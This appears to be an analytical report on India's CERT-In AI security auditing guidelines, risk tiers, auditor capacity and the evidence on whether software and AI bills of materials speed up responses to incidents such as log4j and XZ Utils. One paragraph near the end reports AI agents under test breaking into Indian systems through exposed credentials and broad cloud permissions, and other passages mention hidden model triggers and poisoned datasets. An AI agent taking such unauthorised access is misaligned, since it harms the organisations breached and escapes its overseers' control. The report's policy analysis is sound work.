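*Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies* (Aryan, 2025) described the policy as the first such order to the private sector. CERT-In's wording is softer than that, since organisations "are expected to" have a comprehensive audit at least once a year. The policy is intended for organisations that need or want an audit, so a small software company with no regulator could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to them until they hire an auditor.

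### What the November 2026 guidelines cover

According to Legal 500, the 107-page AI Security Auditing Guidelines apply to AI systems that organisations develop, buy, deploy or operate in India, and to foreign systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. They therefore cover the bank's assistant, whether the bank downloads the base model or rents access to one over the internet.

The guidelines don't cover purely rule-based software that doesn't learn from data, so a loan calculator that applies a fixed formula would not need an AI audit. They treat academic research separately until the system enters a pilot or regular use.

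An audit can cover nine subjects, which CERT-In calls domains:

- governance and accountability
- the quality, privacy and handling of data
- management of the risks of the model
- ethics, bias and fairness
- explainability and transparency
- security and resistance to attack
- monitoring, including whether the model's performance changes over time
- human oversight
- outside suppliers and the AI supply chain.

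Sources disagree about which of the nine domains apply to a low-risk system. The Quint reports that only governance and security apply at the lowest tier and that all nine apply above it, while Aryan reports that all nine apply regardless of risk. The difference matters for AIBOMs, which fit best in the last domain. If The Quint is right, the reviewer of a low-risk system might never ask for the AIBOM, although Hindustan Times reports that every organisation running AI in production must keep one.

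### How the risk score works

An organisation first scores its system from one to four on each of eight factors. Legal 500 names seven of them: the seriousness of possible harm, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, scale, exposure, whether people can reverse the damage, and how well anyone can assess the system. The combined score puts the system in one of four tiers, from Low to Critical. Published accounts of the guidelines don't give the range of scores for each tier.

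The score measures inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, so the bank could not lower its score by pointing to a filter that blocks hostile prompts. This prevents organisations from avoiding an audit by citing untested safeguards.

Some features move a system into a higher tier whatever its score, such as having privileged access to live systems, or having no way for people to reliably stop it, undo its actions or put it into a safe state. Many AI agents will move into a higher tier because people give them access to live systems so they can get work done.

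The table below gives illustrative scores for two versions of the bank's assistant. The first can read only a public list of the documents applicants need. The second can also open customers' files and update their applications.

| Factor | Public list only | Can open and update applications |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of harm | 2: a wrong answer delays a loan | 3: a leak exposes customers' finances |
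| Autonomy | 2: answers without approval but takes no other action | 3: changes records |
| Data sensitivity | 2: old messages may still contain some personal data | 4: income, debts and identity documents |
| Scale | 3: thousands of customers | 3 |
| Exposure | 4: anyone can type to it on the website | 4 |
| Reversibility | 1: staff can correct the answer | 3: nobody can undo a leak |
| Ability to assess | 3: the base model's training data is unknown | 3 |
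| Total out of 28 | 17 | 23 |

The first version averages 2.4 and the second 3.3. If CERT-In's method resembles a simple average, the first would probably be Moderate and the second High. The second might rise further if its ability to update applications counted as privileged access to the live loan system. Neither version should set off the other trigger, as long as the bank has tested that it can switch off the assistant and restore any records the assistant changed.

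The two versions differ in what the bank connected to the model, and their weights could be identical, so a score based on the model's name alone would miss the difference. The example also shows a weakness in the method. Keeping the assistant away from customers' files lowers its score if the bank describes the restriction as part of the design, but should not if the bank describes it as a safeguard. Two honest organisations could therefore put the same system in different tiers.

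### Who audits each tier

| Tier | Who checks the system | How often and how closely |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation itself | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| Moderate | Empanelled auditor | At least once a year, with more formal documents |
| High | Empanelled auditor | At least once a year, with a fuller risk assessment and security tests |
| Critical | Empanelled auditor | As for High, plus continuous monitoring and a simulated attack every year |

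The Quint adds that audits should happen every six months where the risk justifies it. Small firms get simpler requirements only for lower-risk systems, so a start-up with a High or Critical system has to meet the same standard as a large bank.

The auditor must check the organisation's own rating, and if the auditor's rating is higher, the auditor's applies. The Indian Express reports that the audit must also document the system's purpose, the limits on what it may do, its technical design and the security requirements for outside suppliers.

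An organisation needs a fresh audit within three months if auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion, according to Hindustan Times. If the auditor found one critical problem in the bank's model, a hidden trigger, and nothing else, the three-month rule would not apply unless the auditor also gave an unsatisfactory opinion, which would be hard to avoid after such a finding. Under the July 2025 policy, auditors should in any case return to confirm that an organisation has fixed what they found.

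### How an auditor could test an AIBOM

An auditor can confirm that an AIBOM exists by asking for the file, but checking whether it describes the system customers are using takes more work. The auditor could hash the weights and the system prompt on the bank's live server and compare the results with the AIBOM. A program could compare the installed Python libraries with the SBOM. The auditor should also check which tools the model can use, because an engineer may have connected one after the list was written.

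A large bank might have 200 AI systems, too many to check this closely. If 20 of their AIBOMs were wrong, an auditor who picked 20 systems at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one AIBOM was wrong, the chance would be 10%. It therefore makes sense to check all the high-risk systems and sample the rest.

The most useful test is whether staff can use the lists in an emergency. The auditor could name a version of LiteLLM without warning, ask which systems contain it and time the answer. They could also ask for the bank's records of the March 2026 LiteLLM attack, to see how long the search took. CERT-In already advises organisations to tell only key staff about a coming audit, so that nobody tightens security just for it. But accounts of the November guidelines mention only a requirement to keep an AIBOM, and an auditor in a hurry may stop once the bank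 has produced the file.

An audit certificate can also go out of date. CERT-In wants certificates to show the hashes and version numbers of what the auditor examined, and advises developers not to change the code afterwards. A buyer can then confirm that a certificate belongs to version 2.1 of the assistant, not version 2.2. Under the July 2025 policy, a major change calls for a new audit, but the policy's examples of major changes don't include retraining a model. The bank could retrain its assistant on new messages a week after the audit and treat the change as minor.

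When an AI system uses rented models and servers, its owner and suppliers share the audit work. For websites, CERT-In makes the server's owner responsible for auditing the server and the content's owner responsible for auditing the application. By analogy, the cloud company would arrange the audit of its GPU servers, and the bank would arrange the audit of the assistant. The bank can show its auditor a supplier's assurance report, but Legal 500 warns that the bank itself must still understand the risks of how it uses the product.

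### Whether the guidelines are binding

The November guidelines often use mandatory language, but CERT-In did not cite a legal provision, start date or penalty. Press reports differ on whom the guidelines bind. Hindustan Times wrote that they "require" organisations to conduct regular assessments, but noted the missing legal details. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that they bind only empanelled auditors. It quotes an official who said they are "for auditors to use" when examining a large company's AI systems, and that any discussion of a law is separate.

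Legal 500 considers it premature to treat every measure in the November guidelines as enforceable. It contrasts them with the July 2025 policy, in which CERT-In cited section 70B of the Information Technology Act and rule 9 of the 2013 Rules and declared the policy binding on empanelled auditors and "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions".

The July policy's authority over audited organisations is weaker than it appears. CERT-In did not identify the "relevant provisions". It mentioned its power to issue directions and the penalties for disobeying them, but called the document guidelines and did not say it was using that power. A company challenging the policy could argue that CERT-In cannot make advice an order by calling it binding.

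The position of auditors is clearer, because they accept CERT-In's terms to get on its list and can lose their place on it. They have to include CERT-In's guidelines in their audits, so the November guidelines will affect any organisation that has to hire a listed auditor. The Reserve Bank requires the bank to hire one. An unregulated company that builds chatbots doesn't have to, and it could ignore almost everything in the guidelines except the reporting and logging duties it already had under the 2022 Directions.

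Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that non-binding guidelines generally have little effect on an industry. That seems too pessimistic for banks and brokers, whose regulators already require audits, but it may well be right for the companies that make AI systems.

The Quint proposes two remedies. CERT-In could issue formal directions for High and Critical systems, or the financial, insurance and telecom regulators named in its guidelines could make the guidelines binding in their own sectors. The second option would leave out companies without a sector regulator, but a sector regulator could adapt the rules to its firms and enforce them through its existing inspections, which CERT-In does not carry out on that scale.

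### Systems that avoid an audit

An auditor can raise a rating, but a system that its organisation rates Low doesn't need an outside audit, so nobody independent may ever check that rating. The bank would save the cost of an audit by giving its assistant a few 1s instead of 2s, and it could easily defend most of those choices.

The general yearly audit offers some protection, because an auditor examining the bank's computers could ask for its list of AI systems and question the low ratings. But the bank decides the scope of that audit. The July 2025 policy requires auditors to tell CERT-In if they cannot get access to a system within the scope, but this duty does not cover systems the bank left out.

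A bank can also miss a system by accident if employees use it without permission. The Quint cites a 2026 IBM study in which such "shadow" AI, where present, added 17.9 million rupees to the cost of the average Indian data breach. The Quint suggests that CERT-In publish examples of correct ratings for each sector and check a sample of the low ones. Random checks would probably help more than examples, since an organisation that rates its systems low to avoid an audit probably understands the method.

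Cost is one reason firms may be tempted to skimp on audits. The average Indian breach costs 255 million rupees, according to figures in The Quint. At NICSI's price of 1.35 million rupees for a medium application, an audit would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a breach by about half a percentage point. An AI audit may cost more than that, and a small firm would probably lose less in a breach. The firm also has to pay for the audit whether or not a breach would have happened, and customers would bear some of the harm from a breach. In 2023, 47% of the companies in the Nifty 100, an index of India's largest listed companies, did not have regular cybersecurity audits or training.

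### Whether there are enough auditors

A minister told the upper house of India's parliament in February 2025 that 191 firms were empanelled (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The total reached 237 in March 2026, an increase of 24%.

These firms had plenty of work before the AI guidelines. In July 2025, when there were 200 of them, IANS's *Centre conducts over 9,700 cybersecurity audits of critical sectors like power, banking* reported more than 9,700 audits, or about 49 per firm. If only 1% of India's 1.4 million active companies had one AI system in the Moderate tier or above, those companies would need 14,000 AI audits a year.

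Auditors with AI skills may be harder to find than audit firms. The competencies that CERT-In required of auditors in July 2025 cover security technology, processes and reporting, but not machine learning. Someone who is good at breaking into websites may not know how to test a model for a hidden trigger or judge whether it treats loan applicants fairly. The Quint argues that fairness and explainability need statisticians and specialists in the client's field, and notes that CERT-In has not said how many of the 237 firms are qualified to audit high-risk AI. CERT-In also tells firms not to use freelancers, interns or new graduates, so they cannot fill the gap quickly with such staff.

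A shortage of auditors would tempt firms to sell quick audits in which someone runs a program and signs the result. CERT-In discourages audits that rely only on tools, and the rule that three levels of staff must sign each report should help a little. But a client that mainly wants a certificate won't complain about a superficial audit.

The Quint suggests that a thousand companies using the same chatbot could rely on a single audit of its supplier, which would reduce the workload. That audit would cover the model, the supplier's servers and most of the AIBOM. Each company would still need someone to check its own prompts, data and connected tools. For the bank's assistant, these accounted for the difference between a score of 17 and one of 23.

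## Whether disclosure makes systems more resilient

Nobody appears to have measured whether AIBOMs reduce attacks, repair times or losses. The evidence on SBOMs consists mostly of surveys, a small Japanese trial and a comparison by a company that sells security tools. In 2022 a US government board reviewing the response to the log4j flaw spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs. None of the groups reported using an SBOM to find the flaw. A bill of materials can shorten the search for affected systems, but somebody still has to obtain and install the fix.

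### What a list can speed up

A system becomes more resilient if attackers compromise it less often, or if its owners discover their exposure sooner, repair it faster and lose less. The number of bills of materials an organisation keeps does not measure any of these, because a bank could hold a perfect AIBOM for every system and still take a month to repair those systems.

When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the bank has to find the systems that contain it, obtain a fix and install it. A list mainly shortens the search. In the invented figures below, a list cuts search time by 90% for both a large bank and a small lender:

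| | Find affected systems | Obtain a fix | Install it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, no list | 10 days | 2 days | 3 days | 15 days |
| Large bank, with list | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Small lender, no list | 1 day | 20 days | 9 days | 30 days |
| Small lender, with list | 0.1 days | 20 days | 9 days | 29.1 days |

The list cuts the bank's total by 60% and the lender's by only 3%. The lender already knew roughly what it had, and spent most of the month waiting for its supplier and testing the patch.

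The totals understate the benefit if an organisation can contain a flaw before repairing it. Once the lender knew that its loan-enquiry assistant contained the flawed library, it could switch the assistant off. Its customers' data would be exposed for about two hours instead of a day, although the repair would still take 29 days.

### Comparisons with and without SBOMs

The most useful evidence would compare similar organisations with and without SBOMs, or the same organisations before and after adopting them. The closest example seems to be a figure from Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing open-source components. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Sonatype claimed in 2024 that projects using SBOMs to manage their dependencies fixed flaws 264 days faster.

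SBOMs alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Developers can usually see a project's dependencies in its project file or lock file, so they would not need 264 days to find a flawed one. More likely, well-run projects tend both to make SBOMs and to fix flaws quickly. Sonatype also has a commercial interest in the result.

METI, Japan's economy ministry, reports that a trial in the 2022 financial year measured how long it took to check a medical device with about 80 software components, both manually and with an SBOM tool. The manual check involved identifying the components and searching a vulnerability database for each one. The SBOM tool cut the working time by about 70%, even counting the time needed to set it up and learn to use it.

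The trial did not count the price of the tool or the time spent repairing and reporting flaws, which is about the same with or without an SBOM. Suppose a company spends 30 of every 100 hours finding and assessing flaws and 70 repairing and reporting them. Cutting the time for finding and assessing by 70% would save 21 of the 100 hours. The trial also covered only one device, and the saving would be smaller for a company that already uses a scanner to identify components. METI promotes SBOMs, though unlike Sonatype it has no product to sell.

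The academic literature adds little evidence on whether disclosure makes systems more resilient. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* lists 18 papers that mention managing vulnerabilities as a use for SBOMs, but these mentions don't show how well SBOMs work for that purpose. Most of the studies it reviewed found that few organisations used SBOMs for security.

The evidence for publicly disclosing flaws is better. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) describes research by Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors released patches sooner when someone disclosed the flaw. A public SBOM might put similar pressure on a supplier that keeps shipping an outdated library. But commercial software suppliers usually share SBOMs privately, if at all, so only their customers could apply that pressure.

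Radanliev and colleagues' tool saved analysts time in a trial, which is the closest the evidence on AIBOMs comes to measuring an outcome. The trial did not test whether anyone found a compromised model sooner or prevented an attack.

An AIBOM could in principle save more search time than an SBOM. A scanner can recognise many libraries on the bank's servers, but without a record of the base model, engineers may have to compare weights or answers to work out where a model came from. But replacing a model can take weeks of training and testing, so the search may be a small part of the total time. An AIBOM also helps only if it records the component in question, and most of the AIBOMs that researchers generated for popular Hugging Face models named no dataset.

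### The response to log4j

The log4j flaw was a good test for SBOMs because the library was inside thousands of other products, often without the owners' knowledge. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body without regulatory powers, drew on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals for its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

Log4j's maintainers, the Apache Software Foundation, learned of the flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and Apache released an upgrade the next day. Attackers were already trying to exploit it, and five days after the public disclosure the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second. Organisations had a fix almost immediately but often did not know where to install it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of work for one person.

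According to the Board, the organisations that responded best knew where they used log4j. They also had technical staff and established procedures for assessing risks and getting the whole organisation to act. This supports keeping an inventory, but it doesn't show how much the inventory helped by itself, because the same organisations were better prepared in other ways.

The Board wrote that SBOMs "theoretically should" help organisations find vulnerable components, but it found that suppliers described fields in different ways and left out version numbers, which made it hard for customers to process the lists automatically. NTIA's claim that companies with SBOMs quickly learned whether they had log4j could still be true of a few companies outside the groups the Board spoke to.

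The Board's finding carries some weight because the government it reported to was promoting SBOMs at the time, but it is weak evidence against today's SBOMs. The United States had published its minimum elements for SBOMs only five months before the flaw became public, so few organisations could have had SBOMs for most of their software. The Board also had only 90 days and relied on voluntary participation, so its review did not reach every sector.

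CISA had to assemble some of the missing information during the emergency. On 13 December it started a public list of products that contained log4j, and researchers and vendors contributed to it. Suppliers' SBOMs could have provided much of this information in advance.

The log4j case also shows how hard it is to measure compromises. The Board found fewer successful attacks than experts had predicted and no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but many organisations did not record log4j attacks and nobody kept a central register. A company that escaped harm may have been well prepared or may not have been targeted.

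### How many recipients use SBOMs

A list cannot speed up anything if the customer doesn't receive it or never opens it. At the end of 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency surveyed 334 organisations, about 65% of them with more than 250 employees. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) includes these results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| SBOMs supplied with purchased software | 39% never receive them, 39% rarely do and 2% always do |
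| Supplier contracts | 10% have mandatory SBOM requirements |
| Quality of suppliers' SBOMs | 45% say that no more than a quarter of their suppliers meet their requirements |
| Gap between making SBOMs and using them | 23% report a significant gap, 44% a moderate one and 7% none |

Most respondents did not know whether or how their organisation used SBOMs at different stages of software development. Some of these organisations may still use them, since a compliance manager might not know what the engineers do.

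ENISA concludes from the gap that organisations use SBOMs mainly for compliance, but its own figures are more mixed. The most common main use was finding and patching flaws (29%), followed by managing licences (22%) and meeting regulatory requirements (19%). Many organisations may want to use SBOMs for security but lack good enough data. For example, 62% said it was very or extremely difficult to make an SBOM complete.

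These results probably make SBOMs look more common than they are. Organisations that already care about SBOMs are more likely to answer a survey about them, and over 80% of the respondents were companies directly affected by the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA also has a role in carrying out the Act, so it has some interest in showing progress. This makes the finding that recipients rarely get SBOMs more convincing.

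SBOMs are also rare in open-source software. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.56% of the repositories it examined contained an SBOM made for a purpose such as assessing vulnerabilities or managing licences. Sonatype's *10th Annual State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024) counted 60,813 SBOMs and almost seven million components published in a year, or fewer than one SBOM for every 100 components. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* cites a study in which only 46% of the projects that used SBOM generators published the resulting SBOMs. These counts miss SBOMs that developers keep private or make on request.

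Even the SBOMs that developers published for a purpose listed components with severe, unpatched flaws. Some of these flaws may have been false alarms, like most of the warnings that Zhou and colleagues checked. But producing an SBOM had not led every project to update its components.

### What lists would have changed in five incidents

Suppose every organisation had held a complete and accurate list before each of these incidents:

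| Incident | Could the list have prevented it? | Could it have sped up the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j, 2021 | No | Yes, considerably |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | Slightly |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No | Yes, once someone had found the malicious code |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | No | Yes, if organisations had kept their old lists |
| AI-agent intrusions in India, 2026 | No | Only for unpatched software |

For log4j, the list would have needed to include indirect dependencies, because an SBOM that met only the EU's minimum of direct dependencies could have missed the library. A complete list would also have been useful more than once, because researchers reported four more log4j flaws before the end of December and organisations had to return to the same systems for each new upgrade. Nobody could have learned of the original flaw from the list beforehand, since it had been in the code since 2013 without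 anyone reporting it.

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders put malicious code into updates for Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. An SBOM would have named the genuine product and version. Customers could already tell from purchasing records that they had Orion, so a detailed parts list would have added little. They had much more trouble working out what the intruders had done after getting in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the attackers had access to SolarWinds' systems for about 14 months, and their malware waited 14 days before it ran. A signed attestation of how SolarWinds built the update might have revealed the change, unless the attackers also controlled the system that wrote the attestation.

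It is also unclear how much money a list could have saved. METI cites a survey by the security company IronNet in which 85% of 473 companies said the SolarWinds attack had affected them, at an average cost of about 11% of annual revenue. That seems implausibly high, and IronNet had an interest in companies taking such attacks seriously. Even an accurate total would not show which losses came from slow searching.

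A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent two years winning the trust of the only maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library, and then hid malicious code in its test files. Sonatype reports that major Linux distributions were days away from including the malicious version and that it was discovered by chance. An SBOM would have recorded that version's official name, number and hash, none of which would have looked wrong. An organisation might have used its SBOM to look for critical libraries that depended on one volunteer, but it would have had to research the number of maintainers separately.

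For LiteLLM, the bank would have needed a record of past versions. Suppose one of its engineers installed the malicious version 1.82.7 in the morning and upgraded to a clean version in the afternoon. An SBOM made that evening would show only the clean version, although the attackers could already have stolen the bank's credentials. The bank would need the morning's SBOM to know that it had to replace those credentials. It would also need SBOMs for developers' laptops and build servers, since the malware ran on any machine where the malicious version was installed.

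Hidden components played little part in the October 2026 intrusions in India. The AI agents under test got in through exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions, neither of which an AIBOM records. In The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, Sandeep Shukla, a professor in Hyderabad, blamed "our organisations failing to do their job". An SBOM might have helped some victims of the separate criminal campaign, in which attackers also exploited unpatched software. None of the AI agents' victims had noticed the access, so better monitoring would have helped them more than a more complete list of components.

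These five cases are unusual. Attacks become famous partly because they are new or clever, and an SBOM is least useful against an attack nobody has seen before. They are better suited to the thousands of ordinary flaws that appear in public databases each year and never make the news.

### Whether repair is now the bottleneck

Many organisations fail to install fixes that already exist. Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded had a fixed version available at the time. Nearly three years after the log4j flaw became public, 13% of log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions, which lack of publicity cannot explain. Downloads are an imperfect measure of systems in use, because automated tools may fetch the same file many times and researchers may want the old version for tests.

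Repairs were also getting slower. Sonatype reports that in 2017 some projects updated flawed dependencies in under 25 days, while in 2024 several took more than 300 days on average. Some critical flaws took more than 500 days to fix. Sonatype links the delay to the growing number of reported flaws and to maintainers who cannot keep up. These figures cover open-source projects, and a bank with a paid security team may be much faster.

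AI has since widened the gap between finding flaws and fixing them, as the Mythos scan of open-source projects showed. An SBOM cannot help the bank install a patch that nobody has written, nor can it match a component with a flaw that is missing from vulnerability databases. In 2024 the main US vulnerability database had a backlog of 17,656 published but unprocessed entries.

The counter-argument is that knowing one's exposure becomes more valuable as flaws multiply. If a list saves the bank 20 hours of searching per flaw, it saves 200 hours for ten flaws and 20,000 for a thousand. Sonatype estimates that an average application has 13 serious flaws discovered in its components each year. If the bank ran 200 such applications, it would have about 2,600 flaws a year to deal with, or ten every working day, which is too many to search for by hand.

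Finding more flaws is useful only if the bank can decide which ones to fix. Suppose researchers announce 1,000 flaws in a month and the bank's staff can repair 50. A good SBOM might show that 100 of the flaws are in components the bank uses, which is still twice as many as its staff can repair. The bank could then check which of the flawed functions its programs use. If this removed as large a share of the warnings as it did in Zhou and colleagues' small test, about 37 flaws would remain, and the staff could repair them all.

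This calculation assumes an accurate list, which is optimistic given how much the generators that Wang and colleagues tested disagreed. If the list omits a component, the most dangerous of the 1,000 flaws could go unnoticed. Many false alarms could also slow repairs by taking up the time of the people who install patches.

Repair seems to be the main bottleneck for organisations that already have a reasonable inventory. For those that do not, finding affected systems may still take the longest. In both cases, an inventory is more useful when the organisation has people to act on it, so a bank that can afford only one more SBOM tool or one more engineer to install patches should first measure whether finding or repairing affected systems takes longer.

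Pressure from a regulator may also lead companies to fix flaws. In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that it would pursue companies that failed to protect consumers' data from the log4j flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that the warning led many companies to act. A company that has an SBOM but ignores it may respond better to such a warning than to a request for a more detailed list.

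### A study that could settle the question

A government could test SBOMs and AIBOMs by introducing them gradually. CISA's directives, for example, cover about 100 American agencies. Researchers could divide these into five groups of 20 and draw lots for the order in which the groups start. Every six months, another group would begin collecting the lists. Random order matters because the best-run agencies would probably volunteer to go first and would respond faster with or without the lists.

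The researchers would compare agencies that had lists with those still waiting. Suppose both groups normally take ten days to find every affected system. Six months later, the agencies with lists take four days and the others take eight. The lists would appear to have saved six days, but the waiting agencies improved by two days without them, perhaps because they bought better scanners. The researchers would estimate the effect like this:

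effect = (10 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 4 days

Each group should get its new staff, training and search tools six months before it gets its lists. Otherwise a good result might be due to the extra staff rather than the lists. The Cyber Safety Review Board's finding about well-prepared organisations has the same problem.

Compromises are too rare to be the main measure. If 5% of the agencies suffered a serious compromise each year, there would be about five a year. Even if lists halved that number, the difference could easily be due to chance. Response times would give the researchers far more data, because every agency has to deal with many flaws a year.

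*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-assisted security fixes, treats the publication, patching and review of a flaw as separate events. A trial of lists should do the same for the agencies. For each flaw, it should record when:

- the flaw became public
- the agency found its affected systems
- the agency contained the risk
- a fix became available
- the agency installed it.

An independent team should also check whether the agencies found everything, since an agency with a poor list might finish in an hour because it overlooked half its systems. The team could install a harmless test package on selected machines, announce a fake flaw in it and count how many of those machines each agency found. For AI systems, the team could name a base model, ask each agency which of its systems use it, and compare the answers with its own examination of the weights.

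The researchers should count every agency in its assigned group, including those that failed to complete their lists. Leaving those agencies out would make the lists look better than they are in practice. The researchers should also report SBOMs and AIBOMs separately, because good results for Python libraries would be weak evidence that the lists help find a poisoned dataset.

One objection is that the waiting agencies would go without a useful protection for up to two years. But no government could introduce complete lists everywhere at once, and the agencies could keep their existing inventories in the meantime. The results also might not apply to small private companies, which have fewer staff and less power over their suppliers.

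India could run a similar trial in its government departments or, with the Reserve Bank's help, in banks. Before the trial began, CERT-In would have to commit to publishing the results, because its exemption from the Right to Information Act would probably prevent outsiders from obtaining them later.
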